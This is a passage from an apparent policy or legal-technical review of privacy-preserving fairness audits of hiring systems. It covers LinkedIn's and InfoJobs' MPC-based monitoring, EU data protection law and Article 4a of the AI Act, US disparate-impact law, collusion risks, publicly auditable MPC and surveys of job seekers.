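Osoba and colleagues say in their June 2026 paper that LinkedIn uses PPRE in production to measure racial fairness. They report results for two ranking systems and classify both as having low bias.

The first system ranks members. The test takes pairs of neighbours in a ranking and compares how relevant each person later proved to be. If Black members ranked just below white members tend to prove more relevant than those white members, the system is underrating Black members. To have enough pairs, the researchers combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else. They found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six positions.

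This test has a version of the label problem. If relevance depends on how other users respond to a member, and those users discriminate, the test will treat their prejudice as evidence that the member deserved a lower rank.

The second system recommends items to members. The researchers scored each member's recommendations by how close they came to the ideal order, then compared the average scores of all six racial and ethnic groups. They found no significant difference, because the groups' 96% confidence intervals overlapped. But every group scored less than 80% of the average for the full test dataset. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because the test excluded people outside the United States and in some US states, where local privacy laws apply. That would make the people they tested unusual in some way that affected the quality of their recommendations.

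The choice of comparison affected the result. The measure was designed to compare each group with the overall average, and every group did badly on that comparison. Because of the exclusions, the researchers relied mainly on whether the groups' intervals overlapped. That may be the better comparison, but the company being tested chose it.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is also a lenient test for disparities. In the running example, the 95% confidence intervals for the selection rates are about 0.40 to 0.60 for group A and 0.26 to 0.44 for group B. They overlap, so the employer would pass LinkedIn's test, even though its impact ratio is 0.70 and the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Testing the difference directly would avoid this problem.

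The race estimates also make a disparity harder to detect. Weighting people by probability can greatly understate a gap, as it did with North Carolina's voters. Osoba and colleagues say that members with uncertain estimates pull the measured disparities towards zero. Their confidence intervals cover sampling error but not errors in the race estimates, so the results look more certain than they are. The two findings rule out some large disparities among the people tested, but they are weak evidence that the systems treat racial groups equally.

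LinkedIn's protocol prevents either team from seeing everything and reduces what a thief could steal from one of them. LinkedIn as a whole still has the names, locations, self-reported answers and test results, so it could estimate members' race without MPC. Members can opt out, but those who distrust LinkedIn itself have to rely on its internal rules.

LinkedIn chose the metrics, ran both sides of the calculation and wrote the paper, which does not name the two ranking systems. Outsiders can examine the method but cannot check the results. The paper describes no changes to either system, which is unsurprising given its two findings of low bias.

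Building PPRE was expensive mainly because of testing. Many faults appeared only when the two teams' programs interacted, for example when one program tried to read data before the other had finished writing it. Osoba and colleagues estimate that testing cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one party. Two separate organisations would probably find testing even harder, since they would not share computers or managers.

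### InfoJobs' monitoring system

InfoJobs, a job site based in Barcelona, has more than 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies. Its staff worked with computer scientists and lawyers on the design in *Co-designing for Compliance*, published in February 2026. Unlike LinkedIn's system, it relies on what candidates say about themselves and requires an independent third party. It has six modules:

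1. Recruitment decisions. Software scores and ranks the candidates, and recruiters make the final choice. The monitoring does not affect this process.
2. Data collection. Candidates who agree to take part tell the third party their protected attributes.
3. Data deposit. The third party splits the answers between itself and the employer, with dummy shares for people who declined.
4. Secure computation. The employer and the third party use their shares to calculate figures for each group.
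5. Post-processing. Software adds confidence intervals, combines results across jobs or companies and compares them with warning thresholds.
6. Display. A dashboard shows the results and how they change over time.

The measures cover the applicant pool, the software's ranking and the final decisions. Ranking matters because recruiters may never look at candidates near the bottom of a list. Suppose four candidates receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a recruiter's attention, in order of rank. If the two women are third and fourth, women make up half of the candidates but receive only 30% of the attention. This share, called the group's exposure, can reveal a disadvantage before the recruiter has rejected anyone.

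The researchers first checked the calculations on artificial data with 10 to 10,000 candidates. The MPC results differed from those of ordinary calculations by about one part in a billion. InfoJobs then ran the system on all 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 candidates made between January and June 2024. These covered 8,429 job offers and 558 job titles. The run took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines, which is fast enough for daily monitoring.

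The trial shows that a company can fit this kind of monitoring into its existing data systems. InfoJobs used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to give the site, so it could have calculated the same figures without MPC. The trial did not test the most difficult parts of the design, such as whether candidates would tell a third party their ethnicity or disability, and whether enough of them would answer for the results to be reliable.

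The age groups were also broad: under 27, 27 to 37, and over 37. They split the site's candidates into usable groups, but the oldest combined 38-year-olds with 60-year-olds. If employers favoured the 38-year-olds and rejected the 60-year-olds, the group's average could look normal.

InfoJobs also did not involve a real third party. It created both sets of shares and stored them in separate datasets on its own systems, so it could have combined them at any time. The 46 minutes therefore exclude the delays that would arise between two organisations with separate networks and security rules.

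A real third party would add a risk, because in this design it sees each candidate's protected attributes before splitting them. The protocol also assumes that the parties do not collude, and because it has only semi-honest security, an employer could alter its result without detection. This may be acceptable for internal monitoring, since a company that wants to find its own problems has little reason to cheat. The protocol is less suitable for an audit that could lead to a penalty.

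The work at InfoJobs took a data scientist about five months, with help from other data staff and a product manager. Most of that time went into combining data from different sources, calculating results in advance so the dashboard would run quickly, and improving the display. The cryptography was a smaller part of the work than at LinkedIn, perhaps because InfoJobs did not have to coordinate two independent parties.

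Interpreting the results was harder than calculating them. In an example from the dashboard, women make up 39.39% of the applicants for one job, below the site's average of 43.30% but above the average of 35.09% for similar jobs. The first comparison suggests the advertisement may be discouraging women, while the second suggests it is attracting more of them than usual. Developers, sales staff and client companies would all have to know which comparison to use.

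Warning thresholds are also difficult to set, because EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and the right comparison depends on the job. The researchers therefore let users set their own thresholds and treat a warning as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. The lack of agreed thresholds limited InfoJobs' use of the system for automatic alerts. It also lets a company choose a threshold it knows it will meet, unless a regulator or another outsider sets the threshold or at least sees it in advance.

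InfoJobs and its research partners chose the measures and published the code for the MPC protocol, so anyone can inspect it or run it on other data. But outsiders cannot check the trial's results, because the applications and both sets of shares stayed inside the company. *Co-designing for Compliance* does not say whether the ranking software put any group at a disadvantage, and it reports no change to that software or to hiring decisions. The only changes it describes are that InfoJobs' legal and technical staff began working together earlier in AI projects and that the company became better prepared for the EU's rules on monitoring AI systems.

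## What data protection and discrimination law allow and require

InfoJobs tested its monitoring system only on age and gender. Testing it on ethnicity or disability would have triggered stricter rules, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover a person's race or ethnicity, health (which includes disability), sex life, sexual orientation, religion or philosophical convictions, politics and membership of a trade union, as well as genetic data and any biometrics used to identify someone. An audit by age or sex needs only one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds.

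### Why consent is doubtful

The best-known exception is explicit consent, which counts only if the person has a genuine choice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considers a genuine choice unlikely when the organisation asking has power over the person. *Co-designing for Compliance* therefore concludes that an employer generally cannot rely on consent to process sensitive data for fairness monitoring.

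Applicants are under less pressure to answer if an independent third party asks them after they know their results. Some pressure may remain, because a rejected applicant may apply to the same employer again. The dummy shares help by hiding who refused. Regulators need to give guidance on other questions, including who may act as the third party, who should supervise it and how often to monitor.

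People can also withdraw consent at any time, so the parties must be able to find and delete a person's shares. They can do this with the pseudonymous identifier, without reading that person's answer.

### Article 4a of the AI Act, condition by condition

Article 4a of the EU's AI Act allows organisations to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias in AI systems without depending on consent. It relies instead on the GDPR's exception for matters of substantial public interest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted the article, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

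The AI Act distinguishes deployers from providers, which develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. It also has a class of high-risk systems, which includes hiring software. The first paragraph of Article 4a covers providers of high-risk systems, who already had a similar exception. The second paragraph is new and covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Under both paragraphs, the processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

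| | Condition | Consequence for an MPC audit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The organisation must show why it needs people's real attributes |
| (b) | Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | MPC is a measure of this kind |
| (c) | Strict, documented access controls, with confidentiality duties for authorised staff | The parties must control and record who can reach the shares |
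| (d) | No other party receives or accesses the data | Sending shares to a second organisation may break this condition |
| (e) | Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The parties delete their shares and keep only group counts |
| (f) | Records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | The organisation must write down its reasons |

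Condition (a) should be easy to meet in many audits. Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic data consistently understated disparities, which is good evidence that it can't replace real attributes. But the condition could also count against an organisation that wants a readable list, because a regulator might reasonably ask why anyone needs to read the answers if MPC can produce the same selection rates from shares.

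Condition (d) is the hardest to reconcile with MPC. It bars an employer that already holds its applicants' ethnicity data from giving an outside auditor a readable list. Whether the employer may send the auditor secret shares instead depends on whether a share still counts as sensitive data. Article 4a doesn't clearly cover an outside body that collects the answers itself and is neither the provider nor the deployer, so that body needs consent or another exception.

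A system like LinkedIn's avoids both problems because two teams at one company run the protocol and no other organisation is involved. Article 4a therefore fits in-house audits best, although outsiders have the least reason to trust them.

Condition (e) limits long-term audits. An employer would find it difficult to pool ten years of applicants to study a small group if it had to delete the applicants' attributes after one year. It could keep each year's counts and add them up later, but counts for very small groups may identify people.

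### Whether the exception covers systems already in use

*Co-designing for Compliance* appeared in February 2026, while the EU was still negotiating Article 4a. It argues that the existing exception covered only data sets for training, validating and testing a model, and that the proposed amendment would not change this. Monitoring a system after deployment would then still depend on consent. The adopted text supports this argument for providers of high-risk systems, but probably not for deployers.

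For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a allows processing "in accordance with Article 10(2), points (f) and (g)", which concern bias in training, validation and testing data sets. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines testing data as data for evaluating a system before it goes on the market or into service. Live hiring decisions don't fit that definition, although a provider might use them to test the next version of its system.

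The paragraph for deployers doesn't mention Article 10 or data sets. It covers biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Such feedback mostly arises once a system is in use. According to the regulation's ninth recital, deployers' own actions can also cause bias. Most deployers buy finished software and have no training data, so a permission limited to development would be of little use to them.

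However, the same recital makes the wider permission subject to the same "limitations" as the old one, and a court could read these to include the limit to development data. That reading is less convincing, because the paragraph for deployers states its own purpose and takes only its conditions and safeguards from the paragraph for providers.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. If deployers are covered, they have the clearer permission to use sensitive data, but Article 4a expressly gives them no duty to look for bias. A provider could ask its customers to run the audits and send it the group counts, since Article 72 allows monitoring data to come from deployers. A company that builds its own hiring software is both provider and deployer, so it could rely on the deployer's permission.

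The AI Act doesn't specify which measure of disparity a provider must monitor. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The main requirements for high-risk hiring systems apply from 2 December 2027.

### Objections to Article 4a

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the draft in January 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the wider exception in principle, because undetected bias can also harm people, but objected that the draft required processing to be only "necessary", where the old exception had required strict necessity. They also wanted to limit the exception's use outside high-risk systems to sufficiently serious risks, and asked for examples.

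The final text meets most of these requests. It restores the strict necessity requirement for everyone and gives a tool that assesses applications for public permits or licences as an example of a system that may need checking. It lists the kinds of harm that justify processing but doesn't expressly require the harm to be serious. The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that the GDPR still applies in full and that data protection authorities would supervise the processing.

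European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the whole amendment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International and others, warns that Article 4a will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It argues that pseudonymisation is too weak a safeguard because AI tools can re-identify people from detailed records. It also identifies a gap in oversight, because systems outside the high-risk class are exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements.

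MPC addresses the concern about re-identification well, at least for the protected attribute, but it does nothing about the gap in oversight. A company could run a flawless protocol on data it had no lawful reason to collect, and a regulator might never find out.

### Is a secret share personal data?

If shares were not personal data, the GDPR would not apply to a party that held only shares. The most relevant ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), which concerns pseudonymised comments, not MPC. It applies the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in line with the GDPR.

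The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random code that only the Board could match to a name. Some commenters complained that the Board had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

The Court ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could identify their writers. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify anyone in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. A means of identification doesn't count if using it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. But data can become personal again if they pass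 to someone who can identify the people concerned.

This reasoning helps a computing party that has no realistic way to obtain the other shares. But Deloitte could read the comments without knowing who wrote them, whereas the employer knows whose share it holds but can't read the answer hidden in it. The judgment is about identifying people, so it doesn't directly settle whether a random number attached to a named applicant is data about their ethnicity.

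| Who holds what | Knows who the person is | Can read the attribute | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party collecting answers | Possibly | Yes | Sensitive personal data if the person is identifiable |
| Third party holding one share | Possibly | No | Probably not sensitive data if it can't get the other share |
| Employer holding one share | Yes | No | Unsettled, though the rest of the record is personal data |
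| One company holding both shares | Yes | Yes, by adding them | Sensitive personal data |

*Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2020) similarly argues that shares are not personal data if each party can reach only the data it physically holds, but that they are personal data for a party with lawful access to the combined data. Their legal status therefore depends on the contract between the parties as well as the cryptography. An employer with a contractual right to demand the third party's shares would have a much weaker case that the shares it holds are not personal data.

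The UN (2023) describes a precedent from Estonia in a handbook on privacy technology. In 2015, researchers used MPC to link 10 million tax records with 600,000 education records. The country's data protection authority examined the technical and organisational controls and found that the project processed no personal data. An EU research project later concluded that this finding would also hold under the GDPR.

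Roseman Labs, a company that sells MPC, takes the opposite view. Its *Am I legally allowed to use sensitive data?* tells customers that shares remain personal data because the parties can reconstruct the original data from them. The company would benefit from the more lenient answer, so its caution deserves some weight. Helminger and Rechberger (2022) observed in *Multi-Party Computation in the GDPR* that there is little research to settle the matter.

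The Estonian finding is too lenient as a general rule. Somebody has to collect the readable answer or arrange for a browser to split it into shares, and either step involves processing personal data. The Court of Justice also held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing without access to the data. An employer that commissions an audit and decides its purpose could therefore have duties under the GDPR even if its own shares reveal nothing to it.

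In its judgment on the Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice of the European Union also held that the duty to name recipients applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the data will be personal for those recipients. A third party that collects applicants' ethnicity should therefore tell them that the employer will receive a secret share of the data. Otherwise their consent may be invalid.

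The judgment is less reassuring on condition (d) of Article 4a, because data can remain personal for the sender even when the recipient can't identify anyone. An employer that holds readable attributes and sends out shares could therefore still be transmitting sensitive data, even though a single share contains no information about the attributes. The cautious course is to have applicants' devices split their answers into shares, with the applicants' consent, so that the employer never holds the attributes. The audit would then rely on consent instead of Article 4a.

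EDRi warns that a separate EU proposal on data law could narrow the definition of personal data, which would make it easier to treat shares as anonymous. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the data protection authorities strongly object to parts of that proposal.

### What a disparity proves

Data protection law determines whether an organisation may calculate an impact ratio. Discrimination law determines what the ratio means.

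In the EU, someone who claims indirect discrimination must first present facts, which can include statistics, that allow a court to presume it. The employer then has to disprove it. The court considers whether a rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. An impact ratio of 0.70 can therefore be lawful if the rule is justified, and a ratio of 0.85 can be part of a successful claim. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice accepted that even a smaller gap can be evidence if it persists over a long period, which is a reason to repeat audits.

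In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs employment. A claim of disparate impact has three stages:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

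An impact ratio mainly helps with the first stage, and even there it can mislead. Suppose hiring software recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 54 of 100 from group B, and recruiters then hire 50 and 35 of them. The final ratio is 0.70, but the software's ratio is 0.90 and the recruiters' ratio among the people it recommended is 0.78. An audit of only the final decisions would wrongly suggest that the software caused most of the gap. To avoid this, the parties should count the software's recommendations and the recruiters' decisions separately.

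Group totals can't show whether a practice is justified. Using software that favours applicants with a driving licence might be lawful when hiring delivery drivers and unlawful when hiring accountants, even if the ratio is 0.70 in both cases. The employer has to produce evidence about the job, such as a study of whether high-scoring applicants later perform better.

The totals for one model also cannot show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Suppose the employer in the running example removed the applicant's district from its software. The new version might select 44 people from group A and 41 from group B, the same total of 85, with an impact ratio of 0.93. If those people did the job equally well, this would be strong evidence of a better alternative. MPC could calculate the new ratio, but the employer would also need evidence of job performance. Testing many alternatives on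 the same people would also allow the attack that Hamman and colleagues described, in which a developer compares results to learn someone's group.

An aggregate result can't settle an individual claim. A rejected applicant from group B can't tell from a ratio of 0.70 whether a fairer system would have selected them, and even an employer with a ratio of 1.00 may still have rejected someone because of their race.

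Discrimination law also limits how an employer may correct a disparity. Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting scores or setting different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The OATH design uses a separate cut-off for each group, so a US employer could pass OATH's fairness certification with a hiring test that breaks federal law. Removing an unnecessary requirement for all applicants carries less legal risk than using separate cut-offs.

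### US enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies have largely turned away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Its opinion against the four-fifths guidelines followed in June 2026.

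The executive order didn't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. The order matters more for discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules for those organisations, which leaves enforcement to the agencies.

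States can also enforce their own laws. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They say that disparate-impact liability remains constitutional and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes by executive order or memorandum. They also recommend that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair.

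The guidance creates no new rights or duties, and the Justice Department disputes its view of the US Constitution. But these officials can bring cases under their states' laws, so the guidance is good evidence of the legal risk to employers in those states. A company operating across the country would be unwise to stop measuring disparities just because federal agencies have lost interest in them.

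### Credit and New York City's audit law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars most US lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. MPC doesn't remove this restriction, because the rule applies to asking, however well the lender protects the answers.

Regulation B also has an exception for self-tests, which lenders run to check their own compliance. A lender may ask for these attributes if the test produces information that its loan files don't contain. It must tell applicants that answering is voluntary, that the purpose is to monitor compliance and that federal law prohibits discrimination based on the answers. A voluntary survey for an MPC audit could qualify. Using estimates of applicants' race to analyse existing loan files would not count as a self-test, though the lender may still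 do it.

New York City goes further and requires audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require an audit by age or disability.

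The city's guidance doesn't allow auditors to infer race or sex, for example from names, so an audit has to use what people report about themselves. MPC could protect those answers, but a protocol that releases only a pass or fail would not meet the city's rules, because the summary must include the number of applicants and the selection rate for each category, as well as the number of people whose category is unknown.

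These rules can expose people in small groups. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the category's size and selection rate, even if it has only one applicant. MPC can't prevent this, because the law requires the employer to publish those figures.

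## Whether regulators and affected people can rely on the result

An applicant in New York City can read an employer's published selection rates but cannot check them. MPC makes checking harder, because the answers behind the figures exist only as shares that nobody is supposed to combine. A regulator has to believe four things before acting on an impact ratio from an MPC audit, as does an applicant before agreeing to state her ethnicity for one.

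| What they must believe | What could check it | Who could do so |
|---|---|---|
| The computing parties do not pool their shares | Inspection of ownership, contracts, servers and access records | A regulator with powers of inspection |
| The software does what its makers say | Published code and a public proof of the result | Security researchers for the code, anyone for the proof |
| The inputs are complete and true | Receipts for applicants and comparison with application and payroll records | Applicants for their own entries, a regulator or outside auditor for the rest |
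| The metric fits the harm | Publication of the metric before the audit and tests of alternatives | Courts, regulators and the people affected |

The regulator's main worry is that the reported figure is wrong, and it can usually demand records to check it. Applicants can demand very little, and they also risk having their data exposed if the parties collude.

### When the employer pays the third party

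If the employer and the third party pool their shares, they can recover every applicant's answer by adding the shares together, on a laptop and long after the audit. The published impact ratio remains correct, and nothing in the protocol's records shows that they pooled their shares. Malicious security doesn't prevent this, because it stops a party from tampering with the calculation, and they can pool their shares without tampering.

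Protection therefore depends on each party's reasons to refuse. A third party that the employer chose and pays has weaker reasons to refuse because it wants next year's contract. The employer might ask only for the third party's share of the data on one rejected applicant who is suing it. With the third party's help, the employer could also publish a false ratio, which many employers would value more than a list of people's ethnicities.

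A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning third parties to employers from an approved list and paying them from a common fund. A legal ban on combining shares would help too. Deleting the data early limits how long they are at risk, but the parties then can't repeat the calculation to settle a dispute.

The case of Worldcoin, now called World, shows how a regulator might judge such arrangements. The company scans people's irises to confirm that they are real people. It proposed to split the code from each scan between two parties, whose contracts forbade them to merge their shares. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties explains in *Privacy Washing through PETs* (BLOG@CACM) that both parties used Amazon's servers. Bavaria's data protection authority thought Amazon could merge the shares without disproportionate effort, despite the contracts. Shrishak adds that contracts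 are not enough unless a specific law, such as medical secrecy, also prevents collusion. The authority ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to erase the shares that came from its European company's activities (Bavarian Data Protection Authority, 2025).

The company has appealed the decision, according to Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals*. Its chief privacy officer told Biometric Update (*World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*) that the decision concerned processes the company had since abandoned, and that it now splits each code into three pieces.

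The authority held that the shares were personal data whether or not anyone could merge them, because Worldcoin's whole purpose was to recognise individuals. That reasoning doesn't carry over to fairness audits, which have no such purpose. The authority's point about servers still applies, because even with a perfect contract, an employer and a university could store their shares with the same cloud company. A regulator can easily check for this by asking each party where it keeps its shares.

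### When the regulator holds a share

In Kilbertus and colleagues' design, the regulator is one of the computing parties and has no commercial reason to help the employer. Because the regulator takes part, it can also rely on the calculation without trusting the employer's messages, provided the protocol has malicious security.

An authority that can order a company to hand over documents may also be able to order it to hand over its secret shares. The authority could then combine them with its own shares to get a readable list of applicants' ethnicities or religions, without anyone having broken a rule. A later government could do the same with shares that an earlier one had collected in good faith. People who fear the state more than they fear employers would have good reason not to answer questions about their ethnicity or religion.

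Parliament could forbid the regulator to obtain the other shares, or a university could hold a third share in a protocol that stays secure unless all three parties collude. Under either measure, the regulator would still have a conflict of interest, because it may be reluctant to admit that an audit it helped run was faulty.

### Letting outsiders check the calculation

Ordinary MPC gives people who took no part in the computation no assurance that its output is correct. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) describes a protocol that lets anyone with the public transcript of the run check that the output is correct, even if every computing party is corrupt.

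The method relies on commitments to the inputs. Here is a simplified version for the three applicants whose shares the parties added up earlier, two of whom belong to group B. Each applicant's browser draws a random number, r, and publishes a commitment to the group value, z:

commitment = 2<sup>z</sup> × 3<sup>r</sup> (modulo 47)

| | z (secret) | r (secret) | Commitment (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
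| Applicant 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Applicant 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 2 | 10 | 21 |

Multiplying the commitments adds the hidden numbers, and 18 × 8 × 7 is 21 modulo 47. The browsers split z and r into shares, so the computing parties can add them and publish the totals, 2 for z and 10 for r. Anyone can then confirm that 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>10</sup> is also 21 modulo 47. To publish a false count of 3, the parties would have to find another total for r that still gives 21. That is easy with numbers this small, but infeasible with the much larger numbers in real systems. Multiplying secret values requires a longer proof, which the parties produce together.

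Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup*, set out what survives when more parties are corrupt than the protocol can tolerate:

| | Corruption within the limit | Corruption beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | Data secret, result correct | No guarantee of either |
| Publicly auditable MPC | Data secret, result correct | Outsiders can detect a false result, but the data may leak |

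A public proof therefore lets people detect a false ratio if an employer and the third party it pays publish one, but it can't reveal that the two have read applicants' answers.

The main calculation in Baum and colleagues' protocol takes only about twice as much work as in SPDZ, the protocol they adapted. It also needs a lot of preparatory work. *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head* (Baum and Zok, 2026) replaces the method for this preparation with a more flexible one.

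Kanjalkar and colleagues focused on making the proof quick to check. In an auction with 125 bidders and 32 servers, the servers took about 20 seconds to produce the proof, and an outsider could check it in about 50 milliseconds. The whole run took four minutes, 10% longer than without the proof. For a calculation with over a million steps, the servers took 678 seconds to produce the proof, but the proof was about 1.5 KB long and took less than 40 milliseconds to check. Counting selections among 200 applicants is a smaller job than the auction, so the extra computation is not a good reason to leave the proof out.

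Their system needs a one-time setup in which somebody generates secret parameters and then destroys them. Anyone who kept the secrets could forge proofs. Some earlier designs needed a new setup whenever the program changed, which would be inconvenient when an audit adds an ethnic category or fixes a bug.

The proof covers only the inputs on the public list. An applicant can look for her own commitment there and complain if it is missing, but false answers and invented applicants would pass. Someone also has to read the program, because the proof would still be valid if the program left out every job with an unfavorable result. A failed check may not show who cheated, which a regulator needs to know before fining anyone. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) addresses that problem with a protocol that lets anyone identify the cheater.

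The systems at Meta, LinkedIn and InfoJobs gave outsiders no comparable way to check a result.

### What job seekers say they would accept

Applicants are unlikely to read a proof, so their willingness to answer depends on what they think of the audit. He and colleagues recruited 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed the answers of 795, after removing people who failed an attention check or finished in under five minutes. Respondents first read an illustrated explanation of hiring bias and MPC and had to pass a short quiz. They then chose between pairs of audit designs five times, and could reject both. Afterwards they ranked the seven features that differed between designs and rated the options for each. The ratings below are average acceptance scores from 0 to 100, not percentages of people.

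| Feature | Option | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Anonymisation and encryption | 76 |
| | The same, plus distributed storage | 86 |
| Who stores the data | Research centres | 77 |
| | Non-profit organisations | 73 |
| | Commercial companies | 57 |
| Who monitors fairness | Auditing agencies and regulators | 74 |
| | Companies that develop hiring systems | 64 |
| Payment | None | 40 |
| | $5 gift card | 80 |

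The rise from 76 to 86 is encouraging for MPC, but the option was worded favorably. It stated that no single party would have full access to the sensitive data. In the protocol He and colleagues describe, however, the third party creates both shares, so it briefly has the complete answer. The wording also left out the risk of collusion. The option might well have scored lower if its wording had included both weaknesses.

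The low score for commercial companies matters more for the design of an audit, because an employer would probably hire a company if it could choose. The survey is less helpful on whether a regulator should hold a share, because the published ratings leave out the government, even though it was one of the possible data holders in the simulated choices.

What people said mattered to them differed from what influenced their choices. The figures below show the weight of four of the seven features, as percentages of the total for all seven.

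| | When ranking features | When choosing between designs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection | 19% | 15% |
| Type of information collected | 18% | 11% |
| Fairness objective | 12% | 19% |
| Payment | 8% | 24% |

In this kind of analysis, a feature's weight depends on how far apart its options are. Payment ranged from nothing to $5, whereas both privacy options included anonymisation and encryption. Privacy would probably have received much more weight if the survey had offered a design with no protection, so the results don't mean that people care more about $5 than about privacy.

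Respondents also preferred designs that collected more data, with acceptance at 67 for demographic data alone and 75 when the audit also collected hiring decisions and qualifications. He and colleagues suggest that people saw the additional data as more useful for fairness. Non-white respondents were more willing than white respondents to accept anonymisation and encryption alone (80 versus 74). Their greater willingness is a poor reason to give anyone weaker protection, though it does support explaining the benefits of an audit clearly.

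All these choices were hypothetical, and no employer received anyone's data. People who take paid online surveys may also be unusually willing to disclose personal information. He and colleagues recruited 300 additional non-white respondents, so the averages don't describe job seekers in general. Fewer than 1% of respondents were 65 or older.

### What people want to know about the computation

Interviews give a better idea of the reasoning behind such scores. Kacsmar, Duddu and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehension from Chaos*, spoke to 22 people in the United States about four uses of personal data. The interviewers described each use twice, once with ordinary data sharing and once with "private computation", which covers MPC and related methods. All the participants had heard of encryption, but none could say much about MPC.

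The scenario closest to a fairness audit used MPC to study pay gaps. Participants liked its purpose, and nobody found the MPC version unacceptable. They were much less happy about a credit card company and an online company comparing records to see whether advertisements led to sales. Private computation improved their opinion of that scenario, but the purpose still mattered more to them than the technique. Many also insisted on consent, and some wanted companies to ask for it again periodically.

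In the census scenario, private computation made more people object. The private version restricted which questions researchers could ask of the data, and participants wanted to know who would set the restrictions. Some suspected that an organisation could use the restrictions to withhold information. The same suspicion would be reasonable in an audit where the employer decides which figures the protocol releases.

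Participants readily believed that the mathematics worked but doubted that companies would keep their promises. One asked, "do we have cops" to make sure they did. Some were also reassured by things that offer little protection. One thought that nobody could ever recover individual data from an aggregate, but the attacks on small groups and repeated audits can do this. Another assumed that a practice must be legal if a company's terms and conditions mention it.

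Kacsmar and colleagues also had participants write an explanation for the public, with each participant improving the previous version. The final version covered the purpose, the data, the published result and how the data is protected, but left out the cryptography. One participant noticed that an example in an earlier draft, with two men and two women, was too small to hide anyone's age, which suggests that people without technical training can spot a real weakness when they see a concrete case. The sample was small, young and well educated, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of concern exist than of how common they are.

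### Finding the cause of a disparity

An employer can learn from an impact ratio of 0.70 that it may have a problem, but not what to fix. An investigator with readable records would compare the files of the 65 rejected applicants from group B with those of similar people from group A who were selected, and look for the difference. This comparison isn't possible in an MPC audit because nobody knows which files to pull.

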